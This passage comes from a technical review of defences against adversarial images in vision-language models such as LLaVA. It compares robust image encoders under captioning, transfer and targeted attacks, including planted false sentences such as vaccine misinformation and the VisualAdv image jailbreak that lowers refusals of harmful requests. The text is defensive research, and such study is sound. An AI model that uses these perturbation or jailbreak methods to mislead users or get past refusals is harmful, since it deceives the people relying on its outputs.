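However, a robust CLIP fits only models that still contain the original CLIP. *VEAttack* (2025) compares patch vectors from the encoders in LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL and finds that they form widely separated clusters, which it attributes to heavy further training of the encoders in the larger models. According to *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), Qwen3-VL's encoder has a fundamentally different architecture from LLaVA's. A FARE encoder made from CLIP would be of no use in models whose encoders differ this much from the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues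 suggest running FARE on the model's own encoder after training is complete, with that encoder as the target. This seems sensible, but their experiments cover only models with a frozen CLIP.

### Captions and answers under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and OpenFlamingo (9 billion), keeping the projection layers and language models fixed. They tested captions on COCO and Flickr30k, and answers on VQAv2 and TextVQA, which requires the model to read text in a photograph. They attacked 500 random pictures from each dataset and computed clean scores on all available pictures.

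The researchers attacked each combination of encoder and model separately, with full access to its weights, and computed gradients through the robust encoder. They ran APGD for 100 iterations against each of the five human captions that COCO supplies per picture, using low-precision arithmetic to save time. They stopped attacking a picture once its score fell below 10. They attacked the remaining pictures again at higher precision, starting from the most damaging perturbation found so far. For questions, they ran the attack against each of the five most common human answers, then tried to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word" regardless of the question.

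These are the results for LLaVA, with the clean score first and the score under attack at 4/255 second. The captions have CIDEr scores and the answers have accuracy in per cent:

| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 / 30.3 | 57.1 / 15.3 | 66.9 / 21.8 | 24.1 / 8.8 |
| FARE² | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.1 / 17.5 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 |
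| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 9.3 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 22.8 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 10.9 |

With the original CLIP, LLaVA loses nearly all its performance under attack. With FARE⁴, its COCO score under attack is a little over a third of the clean score with CLIP. That is far above the 3.1 it gets with CLIP under attack, but the captions are still poor. As in classification, FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly on clean images. Under attack the advantage is smaller, and TeCoA⁴ scores slightly higher on VQAv2.

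The results for OpenFlamingo are similar, despite its different language model. The original CLIP scored 79.7 on clean COCO pictures and 1.1 under attack at 4/255, TeCoA⁴ scored 66.9 and 21.6, and FARE⁴ scored 74.1 and 22.8. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried the encoders in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, but only on clean pictures, because attacks on it would have taken too much computation. On COCO, CLIP scored 119.1, FARE⁴ 101.4 and TeCoA⁴ 88.2. The same encoder files worked in three finished models without adjustment.

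Other groups have since found much the same pattern. The closest repetition is *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* (DAFT), which trained its own FARE and TeCoA encoders at 4/255, put them into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked 1,000 images per dataset in two stages. On COCO, CLIP scored 121.6 on clean images and 4.1 under attack at 4/255. TeCoA scored 90.9 and 32.9, FARE scored 107.8 and 45.2, and the paper's own method, DAFT, scored 105.3 and 48.1.

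These encoders were trained on COCO photographs instead of ImageNet, though, which probably inflates their COCO scores. FARE's clean score was 11% below CLIP's on COCO but 31% below it on Flickr30k. In the 2024 experiments, where the encoders were trained on neither dataset, the losses were 11% on COCO and 21% on Flickr30k.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) gives 94.0 and 41.1 for LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ on COCO, both slightly above the original figures. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at LLaVA-1.5's usual resolution of 336 by 336 pixels and measured 108.7 on clean COCO pictures and 67.2 at 4/255, compared with 121.3 and 12.9 for CLIP. Their attacked scores are higher because they ran APGD only once per picture. It's unclear whether they swapped the encoder without retraining the rest of the model, since they call FARE a plug-and-play method but list it among models that they say went through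 LLaVA's standard two-stage training.

A robust encoder helps much less against stronger attacks, but the finding that it helps is about as well established as any in this field.

With the robust encoder, the model correctly answers a larger share of harmless questions about perturbed pictures. That can prevent some harm, for instance to a blind user who relies on a caption to cross a road, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues tested that separately, with jailbreak images.

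### When someone plants a sentence

In the targeted test, a third party tries to make LLaVA give an honest user a chosen sentence, which is closer to an actual harm. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 pictures each. They ran 10,000 iterations of APGD per attempt because shorter attacks succeed less often when the allowed perturbation is small. For five of the sentences, they drew the pictures at random from COCO. For the sixth, "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", they hand-picked stock photographs of patients and syringes to make the false caption believable.

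| Encoder in LLaVA | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA² | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE² | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 0% | 0% |
| FARE⁴ | 0% | 0% |

This is the best result in the paper, and the attack is realistic. The encoders trained at 2/255 failed only a few times, mostly when the planted sentence advised the user to sell stocks. Those trained at 4/255 never failed. TeCoA⁴ blocks the planted sentence as well as FARE⁴ does, but FARE is preferable here because it gives the user a better description of the image. In one example, the attacked picture shows two horses in snow, and the attacker wants LLaVA to insult the user. LLaVA outputs the insult with CLIP, describes a black dog with TeCoA⁴, and describes a horse with FARE⁴.

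A success rate of 0% in 150 attempts doesn't rule out a small true success rate. If the true rate were 1%, all 150 attempts would fail about one time in five, and 1% might be enough for an attacker who can post thousands of pictures. The test also counts an attack as successful only if the model reproduces the planted sentence exactly. One attacked photograph shows a man skiing downhill, and the planted sentence says that financial markets are crashing. With FARE⁴, LLaVA describes a man standing in front of a computer screen. The attack failed by the paper's criterion, but the caption is still wrong and may have shifted towards the planted sentence.

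Later results only partly agree. In *Double Visual Defense*, LLaVA with TeCoA or FARE also withstood the targeted attack at smaller budgets, but did much worse at 16/255. Malik and colleagues tried three target captions on 25 pictures each, again with 10,000 iterations. They describe FARE's resistance as partial at 4/255 and found the attack largely successful at 8/255. Their higher resolution may explain some of the difference at 4/255, because a 336 by 336 pixel picture has more than twice as many values to perturb as a 224 by 224 one, the size Schlarmann and colleagues trained on. The perfect score at 4/255 probably doesn't hold for FARE encoders in general.

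The protection is for the user who looks at somebody else's picture, since only there does the attacker have to keep the perturbation small.

### Images made for the original encoder

The attacks so far assume that the attacker has the robust encoder's weights. In a transfer attack, a lazier attacker would compute one set of pictures on the ordinary CLIP and spread them widely. Schlarmann and colleagues took COCO pictures that they had perturbed at 4/255 against OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, both with the original CLIP, and showed them to models with other encoders. These are the CIDEr scores of the receiving model:

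| Pictures computed against | Receiving model | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | FARE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | LLaVA | 25.5 | 93.5 | 108.8 | 115.9 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA | 3.1 | 95.7 | 105.3 | 115.5 |
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 69.9 | 79.9 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 65.0 | 75.7 | 78.0 |

Adversarial perturbations that transfer well between models using CLIP have almost no effect on models with a robust encoder. FARE², which was trained against smaller perturbations, scores highest under these transferred attacks, presumably because they barely affect it and it stays closest to CLIP on clean images.

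Some of the scores are too high. LLaVA with FARE⁴ gets 108.8 on these attacked pictures but only 102.4 on clean ones, and the perturbation can't plausibly have improved the pictures. The clean score comes from the full dataset and the attacked score from the sample of 500, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The same mismatch makes the loss under attack look slightly too small in the earlier comparison of 102.4 with 40.9.

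The transfer test did not cover perturbations computed on a robust encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues have published their FARE encoder, so anyone can download it and run this stronger attack. If many developers adopted the same FARE encoder, attackers would have more reason to target it, and the resulting pictures might well work across models that use it, as pictures made against CLIP now do across models that use CLIP. A robust encoder that few people use would get some extra protection from being obscure, but it would lose that protection as it became popular.

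### What the swap costs on ordinary pictures

Most pictures that a model receives are unperturbed, and the robust encoders do worse on these, as the lower caption scores show. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran two tests of particular abilities of LLaVA. In POPE, the model answers yes or no to whether a named object is in a picture. Some questions about absent objects name things that are common in photographs, or that usually appear alongside what the picture does show. ScienceQA contains school science questions, and the researchers used about 10,000 that come with an image and an explanatory text.

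| Encoder in LLaVA | POPE (F1) | ScienceQA (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.5 | 64.5 |
| FARE² | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| TeCoA² | 75.9 | 61.1 |
| FARE⁴ | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 72.2 | 59.9 |

F1 combines two shares, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and the share of the objects present that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

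With FARE⁴, the fall in F1 from 84.5 to 76.3 removes nearly half of LLaVA's advantage over a model that ignores the image and always answers yes. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are absent from the image, so such a model would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. Malik and colleagues found about the same loss with their own FARE encoder, from 86.4 to 77.1, and a somewhat larger one with Sim-CLIP, to 74.3.

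POPE tests for hallucination, but a model can also get a low F1 by missing objects that are in the image. In several examples Schlarmann and colleagues show, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ answers "no" when the object is there.

The loss on ScienceQA is much smaller, at 2.2 points for FARE⁴. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that a robust encoder doesn't impair the model's ability to reason. That may be true, since the language model hasn't changed, but ScienceQA is not very sensitive to degraded vision. Its questions come with a written explanation, and some of them probably don't require a close look at the image.

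Poor image recognition matters for safety because a model can only refuse what it recognises. One of the stock photographs shows gloved hands with a small container. With CLIP, LLaVA's caption for the unperturbed picture is "A person wearing gloves holds a vial of liquid." With TeCoA⁴ the person holds "a blue object", and with FARE⁴ a box. If a user photographs a bench with labelled bottles on it and asks what to add next, the typed question is harmless and only the picture might alert the model. A model that sees a box has no grounds for refusing. Models can also report dangerous objects that aren't there. When asked whether there is a knife in a POPE picture that contains none, LLaVA wrongly answers yes with all three encoders. A model that makes such mistakes more often may refuse harmless requests.

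The model's ability to read text in images declines most. On clean TextVQA pictures, FARE⁴ lowers LLaVA's accuracy from 37.1% to 27.6%, a loss of about a quarter. Malik and colleagues measured a fall from 42.9% to 31.0%, and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* reports a fall from 45.3% to 26.4%. Poorer reading could make it harder for a model to follow a photographed request for bomb-making instructions, but a model that reads only part of the request may answer the part that sounds innocent.

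## Building a model around an encoder trained for robustness from the start

A plug-in encoder has to work with a language model trained on the original CLIP's vectors. Developers can instead choose a very robust encoder, whatever its vectors look like, and train the projector and language model on its output. This is less convenient than swapping encoders because they have to retrain each vision-language model, but it lets them use an encoder adversarially trained on billions of web images rather than on two passes through ImageNet.

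*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) built LLaVA around an encoder trained for robustness from the start. It rejected adversarial training of the whole model as too computationally demanding and too damaging to visual reasoning. A 2026 paper by Malik and colleagues adds better encoders, a defence that puts noise on the input image, and adversarial training of the language model itself. Its experiments suggest that the damage to visual reasoning depends on the encoder.

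### Adversarial training on web data

Most of the robust encoders in both papers come from AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues built in 2024 to scale up adversarial training. They first trained the image encoder on perturbed pictures and their captions, using web datasets of around a billion pairs or more and keeping CLIP's text encoder frozen. They then adversarially fine-tuned the image encoder on ImageNet's labels. AdvXL-H and the larger AdvXL-G went through both stages, while AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H went through only the first. AdvXLCLIP-L is a ViT-L/14, the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA.

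*Double Visual Defense* gives a detailed recipe for a similar encoder, ΔCLIP. Its loss is CLIP's own matching loss with an attack inserted:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{con}}(x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is a batch of pictures, $y$ their captions and $\theta$ the weights of the image encoder. The attack searches for perturbations that make pictures match the wrong captions in the batch, and the weight update restores the right matches. TeCoA does something similar with 1,000 class names instead of captions. With captions, the encoder also has to represent details people mention when describing a picture, such as colours, actions and words on signs. The developers mixed the original web captions with machine-written ones in equal parts and added a loss for generating captions.

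Training began with small images to save compute. The encoder processed about 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two attack steps each, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. The attack budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Counting each attack step and each weight update as one pass, training required about 18 billion passes, over 600 times as many as FARE. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

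The gain in zero-shot classification is often large but varies across datasets. On Stanford Cars, ΔCLIP classifies 88.0% of pictures correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 12.7% for FARE⁴. On ImageNet, it scores 60.0% under the same attack, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA⁴, even though TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels. ΔCLIP does worse on the satellite photographs in EuroSAT, where it scores 37.8% on clean pictures, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP, and 5.0% under attack, compared with 11.1% for FARE⁴.

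### Testing an encoder before building the model

Training LLaVA around every robust encoder would be slow, so Malik and colleagues use a cheaper test to choose among them. They learn a matrix $W$ that maps the robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's space, and change nothing else. For a picture $x$, a robust encoder $\phi_r$ and CLIP's image encoder $\phi_c$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = 1 - \cos(\phi_c(x), \, W\phi_r(x))$$

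averaged over a batch. Take an encoder that swaps two of CLIP's numbers, so that a picture with the CLIP vector (6, 8) gets (8, 6). Without a map, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. A matrix that swaps the numbers back brings the loss to zero. Such an encoder would be useless as a plug-in, but its vectors hold everything that CLIP's do, and a newly trained projector could work with it perfectly well.

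The map can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. If an encoder gives a red car and a blue car the same vector, no matrix can separate them. Training an encoder only to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels does little to make it preserve a car's colour.

After fitting $W$, the researchers compare the mapped vectors with CLIP's text vectors for class names and attack the combination with ten PGD steps at 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G stayed accurate on a range of datasets, while encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse. In the earlier version of the test in *Robust-LLaVA*, the smaller ImageNet-only encoders fell below 60% on every dataset. That version minimised squared distance instead of the cosine loss, and the algorithm in the 2026 paper's appendix still does, so it isn't clear which loss produced the newer results. The choice of loss probably matters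 little, since the classification doesn't depend on the length of the vectors.

Malik and colleagues present this test as a way to predict which encoders will work in a full model, and its predictions held for the encoders they tried. But they built only three of the robust encoders from the published test into LLaVA. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well in both the test and LLaVA, and an ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 did badly in both. AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder they eventually chose, isn't in the published test. Because both successes came from the AdvXL family, anything else that sets AdvXL apart from the ViT-B/16, such as its size, would have predicted these results equally well. The test seems reasonable as a filter that takes little compute, but it would take more encoders to show that it predicts much.

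### Captions and answers under a stronger attack

Malik and colleagues train the full model in LLaVA-1.5's usual two stages, with a 7-billion-parameter language model, but replace CLIP with a robust encoder. They attack the model in two ways. The weaker attack is a single APGD run of 100 iterations against one human caption or answer. The stronger, APGD-Ensemble, is essentially the series of APGD runs that Schlarmann and colleagues used for FARE, with several human captions or answers per picture and a second, more precise round for pictures that withstand the first.

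The following scores are for the APGD-Ensemble attack at 8/255, twice the budget used to train FARE⁴, Sim-CLIP⁴, the ViT-B/16 and AdvXL-G. Caption scores are CIDEr averaged over COCO and Flickr30k. Answer scores are per cent accuracy averaged over VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and VizWiz (questions from visually impaired people).

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
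|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE⁴ | short, on ImageNet | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | short, on ImageNet | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | from scratch, on ImageNet | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-G | web pairs, then ImageNet | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web pairs | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

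LLaVA's caption score under attack is more than three times as high with AdvXLCLIP-L as with FARE, and it also does better on clean pictures. This is the fairest comparison available, because the two encoders are the same size and Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at LLaVA's full resolution. Even with AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA keeps only about 43% of its clean caption score under attack, compared with 15% with FARE.

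A weaker attack would have hidden much of this difference. After a single APGD run at 8/255, FARE's average caption score is still 39.0, but the stronger attack cuts that by two thirds. AdvXLCLIP-L's score drops by only about a third, from 64.1 after the single run to 41.6 under the stronger attack.

VizWiz is the only dataset where FARE stays ahead under the strong attack, with 23.9% against 23.0%. But VizWiz may be a poor measure of visual ability. In *Double Visual Defense*, LLaVA scores higher on clean VizWiz images with TeCoA⁴ (55.7%) than with the original CLIP (54.1%), although TeCoA⁴ is clearly worse on other visual tasks.

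The second stage of AdvXL's training, on ImageNet, is harmful for this purpose. On COCO, AdvXL-H, which went through that stage, scores 106.3 on clean pictures and 43.9 under attack, while AdvXLCLIP-H, which skipped it, scores 122.7 and 57.2. The difference is largest for reading text in pictures. On clean TextVQA pictures, LLaVA answers 42.3% of the questions correctly with AdvXLCLIP-H, about the same as with the original CLIP (42.9%), but only 21.0% with AdvXL-H. Reading text doesn't help an encoder predict ImageNet labels such as dog breeds, so fine-tuning on them does nothing to preserve that ability.

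Malik and colleagues also compared their models with AdPO, which trains CLIP's encoder to prefer the description of the clean picture. AdPO did better than FARE on both clean and attacked pictures, but it was similarly limited under the APGD-Ensemble attack. In OpenFlamingo, AdvXLCLIP-L again outperformed both CLIP and FARE on every task when clean and attacked scores were averaged.

*Double Visual Defense* supports the general result with a different encoder. At 8/255, LLaVA scores 76.4 on COCO with ΔCLIP, 30.4 with FARE⁴ and 2.6 with the original CLIP. On clean images, LLaVA with ΔCLIP scores 120.1, almost as high as with CLIP. Part of the lead over FARE probably comes from ΔCLIP's larger size and higher resolution, as it takes images at 336 by 336 pixels and the FARE encoder in this comparison takes them at 224 by 224. Comparing scores across the two papers is also unsafe, because FARE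 gets 30.4 on COCO at 8/255 in this paper and 17.9 in the other.

### Planted sentences and transferred pictures

Malik and colleagues found that the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the targeted attacks at 8/255 that largely succeeded against FARE, and still captioned the images well.

*Double Visual Defense* reports a different result from Malik and colleagues for FARE at 8/255. Only one of 60 attempts succeeded, using six target sentences with ten pictures each. This may have been an easier test, because the attack ran for half as many iterations and the encoder's lower resolution gave the attacker fewer pixels to change. It is probably safer to plan for Malik and colleagues' finding.

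The number of successful attacks also doesn't show how good LLaVA's captions were when attacks failed. At 4/255, where no attack succeeded against any of the robust models, captions of the attacked pictures scored on average 65.2 with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE and 121.1 with ΔCLIP. The ΔCLIP captions were about as good as those for clean pictures.

At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65% of attempts with FARE, 55% with ΔCLIP and 26.7% with TeCoA. *Double Visual Defense* hypothesizes that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to ignore the image when answering, which would make it harder to steer but also less useful. Robust pretraining alone gave little protection from planted sentences at this budget.

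The researchers also looked at the pictures the attack produced against their most robust models. At 16/255, some seemed to contain legible parts of the target sentence. The algorithm only followed gradients and wasn't designed to write text, but drawing the words "Sell your stocks" in the picture was apparently one of the most effective ways left to make the model output them. Robustness to perturbations doesn't help against this, because a good encoder is supposed to convey the text in a picture. As encoders become more robust, attackers may have to rely more on visible content.

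Malik and colleagues also tested transfer from robust encoders, which the FARE experiments had left open. They computed pictures at 8/255 against LLaVA with one encoder and showed them to LLaVA with another. These are the COCO scores:

| Pictures computed against | Shown to CLIP | Shown to FARE⁴ | Shown to AdvXL-H | Shown to AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE⁴ | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
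| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |

Adversarial images computed against FARE greatly lower the score of a model with ordinary CLIP, which is 126.5 on clean images, but hardly affect the AdvXL models. FARE starts as CLIP and is trained to stay close to it, so an attack that overcomes FARE's added robustness presumably exploits features the two still share. All these models contain the same language model, but sharing it wasn't enough to make attacks transfer. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mostly on the encoder.

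They also describe transfer within the AdvXL family as strong, but these scores show little sign of it. Adversarial images computed against AdvXL-H lower AdvXL-G's score by about 15 points, and they lower the score of FARE, which is outside that family, by about 21.

### Training the language model on attacked pictures

So far, the projector and the language model have learned only from clean pictures. In adversarial instruction tuning, developers attack the pictures in LLaVA's second training stage as well:

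$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, p, y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the projector and the language model, and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer $y$ to the prompt $p$. If the picture shows a pizza and the user asks what is on the table, PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the word "pizza" less likely. The weight update then makes "pizza" more likely for that perturbed picture. Unlike in FARE's training, the attack runs through the whole model, as a real attacker's would. Malik and colleagues use three PGD steps at 4/255 and leave the encoder frozen.

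With ordinary CLIP, this fails. The average caption score on clean pictures falls from 100.3 to 54.8, and answer accuracy falls from 54.5% to 36.5%. Robustness doesn't improve either. Under APGD-Ensemble, both scores stay at about zero, and under a single APGD run at 8/255, the caption score drops from 5.1 to 1.8. In *Double Visual Defense*, the model crashed completely in the same experiment.

The likely reason is that a small perturbation moves CLIP's vectors so far that the language model can no longer use them to identify what the picture shows. If the vectors for a pizza look like those for a bus, the language model can lower its loss only by relying less on the picture and more on the question. The scores fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. They fall by almost half for captions, which have to come from the picture, and by a third for answers, which a model can sometimes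 guess from the question.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the vectors of an attacked picture still resemble those of the clean one, and extra training can make use of them. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, this training raises the average caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 and answer accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean pictures, it lowers the caption score from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. This is a poor trade for captions, which lose more on clean pictures than they gain on attacked ones, but a better one for answers. Against a single APGD run at 4/255, the extra training makes almost no difference, so it seems to help only when the attack is strong.

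When Malik and colleagues attacked the images in the first training stage as well, the model did no better on captions (42.0) and only very slightly better on answers (30.7%). Using one or five attack steps gave slightly worse results than using three.

Unfreezing the encoder had the largest effect. When the training also updated AdvXLCLIP-L, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1, compared with 41.6 for the model without adversarial tuning. Web-scale training had made the encoder robust, and brief training with weak attacks undid some of that. Clean scores rose slightly, which suggests that the tuning traded robustness for a better fit to the training data.

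*Double Visual Defense* does update the encoder during this stage, at a twentieth of the base learning rate, and reports larger gains for the resulting models, named Δ²LLaVA. Training with five attack steps at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4% and the COCO score from 76.4 to 81.3, but lowered the clean COCO score from 120.1 to 108.6. The success rate of planted sentences at 16/255 fell from 55% to 3.3%, the strongest evidence for adversarial instruction tuning in either paper.

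The two findings about the encoder can both be right, since a low learning rate and stronger attacks during training may each protect it. However, *Double Visual Defense* reports no results for a frozen encoder, so its models might have done even better with one.

### What these models lose on ordinary pictures

On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, the new encoders recover most of what FARE lost. Malik and colleagues report an F1 of 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.8 after adversarial tuning, compared with 77.1 for FARE and 86.4 for the original CLIP. *Double Visual Defense* gives 84.8 for ΔCLIP and 85.9 for CLIP. Malik and colleagues write that training for robustness improves the model's grounding in the picture. It does compared with the FARE and Sim-CLIP models, but the original CLIP still scores highest.

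Bad weather and poor cameras are a bigger problem. The researchers degraded COCO pictures in 15 ways, at five levels of severity, and measured how much of its caption score each model lost between the mildest and the most severe level. These are some of the losses, in per cent:

| Degradation | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
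| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 47.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

Malik and colleagues emphasise that their encoders outperform the other robust ones, which is true in most rows. But the original CLIP performs far better in fog and low contrast than any of the adversarially trained encoders. This is plausibly because adversarial training makes an encoder ignore small differences between pixel values, which an attacker could have introduced. In fog, small differences are all that remains of the scene. A captioning tool for blind pedestrians might well be safer with ordinary CLIP, because fog is much more common than attacks.

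Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA two encoders, a robust one and the original CLIP, but the combination lost most of the robust encoder's protection. With AdvXL-G and CLIP together, the clean COCO score was 125.9, close to the 126.5 of CLIP alone. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, it fell to 18.1, whereas AdvXL-G alone scored 93.2. The language model evidently learned to rely on CLIP's vectors, which are more informative on clean pictures, so the attacker needed to disturb only those. Combining AdvXL-G with FARE gave 64.8 under the same attack, close to the 61.1 of FARE alone.

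### Whether closeness to CLIP is the limit

Malik and colleagues argue that methods such as FARE limit robustness by forcing the encoder to stay close to CLIP's original space so that it remains compatible with existing models. They attribute their own models' better results to avoiding this constraint. The improvement is solid, but their explanation for it is less well supported, and some of their own experiments point to a different one.

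Plug-in encoders work under two restrictions. They have to stay near CLIP, and the language model can't adapt to them. The second restriction doesn't seem to matter much for robustness. The appendix lists scores for models in which, according to the captions, the researchers trained the whole language model around each encoder, FARE included. With FARE, LLaVA then scored 117.3 on clean COCO pictures and 18.0 under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. AdvXL-G scored 110.4 and 47.1. So even a language model that had adapted to FARE's vectors was easy to attack through them. (The captions may not hold for every row, as the Sim-CLIP scores are identical to those in the main results.)

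That leaves the encoder. Training an encoder without holding it close to CLIP has not been enough by itself to make it more robust than FARE. The ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 had no tie to CLIP and did worse than FARE. TeCoA's loss lets the embeddings drift far from CLIP's, and TeCoA is about as robust as FARE in classification, where no projector is involved. Malik and colleagues count Sim-CLIP among the constrained methods, but its loss has no term that holds it to the original CLIP, and it is also no more robust than FARE.

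An encoder can also, in principle, both match CLIP and be robust. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one pixel, so a perturbed picture is almost never within 4/255 of both. An encoder could therefore give each photograph the same vector that CLIP does and keep that vector constant under every perturbation of up to 4/255. Training a real network to do this may still be hard, and CLIP's particular vectors may make it harder.

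*Double Visual Defense* instead attributes the problem to ImageNet, arguing that short fine-tuning on a small, uniform dataset makes the encoder overfit, so its robustness doesn't carry over to other kinds of images. The damage from AdvXL's ImageNet stage fits this explanation well. The amount and variety of adversarial training probably explain more of the gap than closeness to CLIP does, though AdvXL and ΔCLIP differ from FARE in both their training and their closeness to CLIP, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

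Training an encoder with FARE's loss on billions of web images would distinguish between the two explanations, but none of these papers does this. If such an encoder were about as robust as AdvXLCLIP-L, developers could get most of the added robustness and still plug the encoder into models they have already trained.

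## Tests with perturbed images meant to draw out harmful answers

Schlarmann and colleagues, Hossain and Imteaj, and Malik and colleagues each tested whether an attacker can make a model with a robust encoder comply with harmful requests, which caption scores and planted sentences don't measure. All three groups used VisualAdv, an attack that Qi, Huang and colleagues published in 2023, so most of the evidence concerns a single attack.

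VisualAdv perturbs one image per model, optimizing it to make the model produce a small set of derogatory sentences about groups of people. The attacker then sends that image with other harmful requests, and if the attack works, the model refuses fewer of them. Because the attacker is the user, the researchers allowed much larger perturbations than the 4/255 they had trained against.

### Forty requests to LLaVA

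Schlarmann and colleagues attacked three versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, each using a different image encoder. They gave each version its own perturbed image and 40 harmful requests, then counted how many requests it answered. They also counted the answers with an unperturbed image.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unperturbed | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
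| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With the original CLIP, the number of harmful answers doubles at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and reaches 36 out of 40 at 64/255. With the robust encoders, it stays nearly flat up to 32/255, eight times their training budget, and then jumps. The counts support Schlarmann and colleagues' conclusions that robust encoders help even at budgets far above those used in training, and that TeCoA and FARE help about equally here, although FARE does better on ordinary pictures.

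### What the attack adds

The paper doesn't separate the harm the attack causes from the harm that was there before, but subtracting the first column of its counts from the others does. These are the harmful answers that the perturbation adds to each model's own baseline:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Baseline | Added at 16/255 | Added at 32/255 | Added at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
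| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Without the attack, there are 12 harmful answers with CLIP and 13 with FARE, so FARE does not lower the baseline. It does reduce the number of harmful answers the attack adds. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the attack adds 12 with CLIP and 2 with FARE, a reduction of 83%. The reduction is 81% at 32/255 and 58% at 64/255.

The totals alone give a different impression because they fall by only 38% at 16/255, from 24 to 15. That figure combines a large effect on the harmful answers caused by the attack with no effect on those the model gives without it, so it would change if the same encoder went into a model with a different baseline. The same protection would look like a reduction of about 83% in a model that refused all 40 requests without an attack, and would be hard to see in one that answered 30 of them anyway.

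A high baseline also leaves fewer refusals for the attack to overturn, but this hardly matters here because LLaVA refused nearly the same number of requests before the attack, 28 with CLIP and 27 with FARE. At 64/255, the attack increased the number of answers by an amount equal to 86% of these refusals with CLIP and 37% with FARE, so the increase relative to initial refusals was again 57% smaller with FARE.

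With FARE at 16/255, the baseline accounts for 13 of the 15 harmful answers, so an encoder that completely cancelled the perturbation would prevent only about two more. Schlarmann and colleagues note that their method protects only the visual input.

These are net changes, and some individual answers moved the other way. With TeCoA, the total is 14 at both 16/255 and 32/255, but at 32/255 LLaVA answers one more request for disinformation and one fewer that attacks people's identity. The paper gives no count for requests sent without a picture, so any effect of the harmless picture itself can't be separated from the baseline.

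### Which requests the attack unlocks

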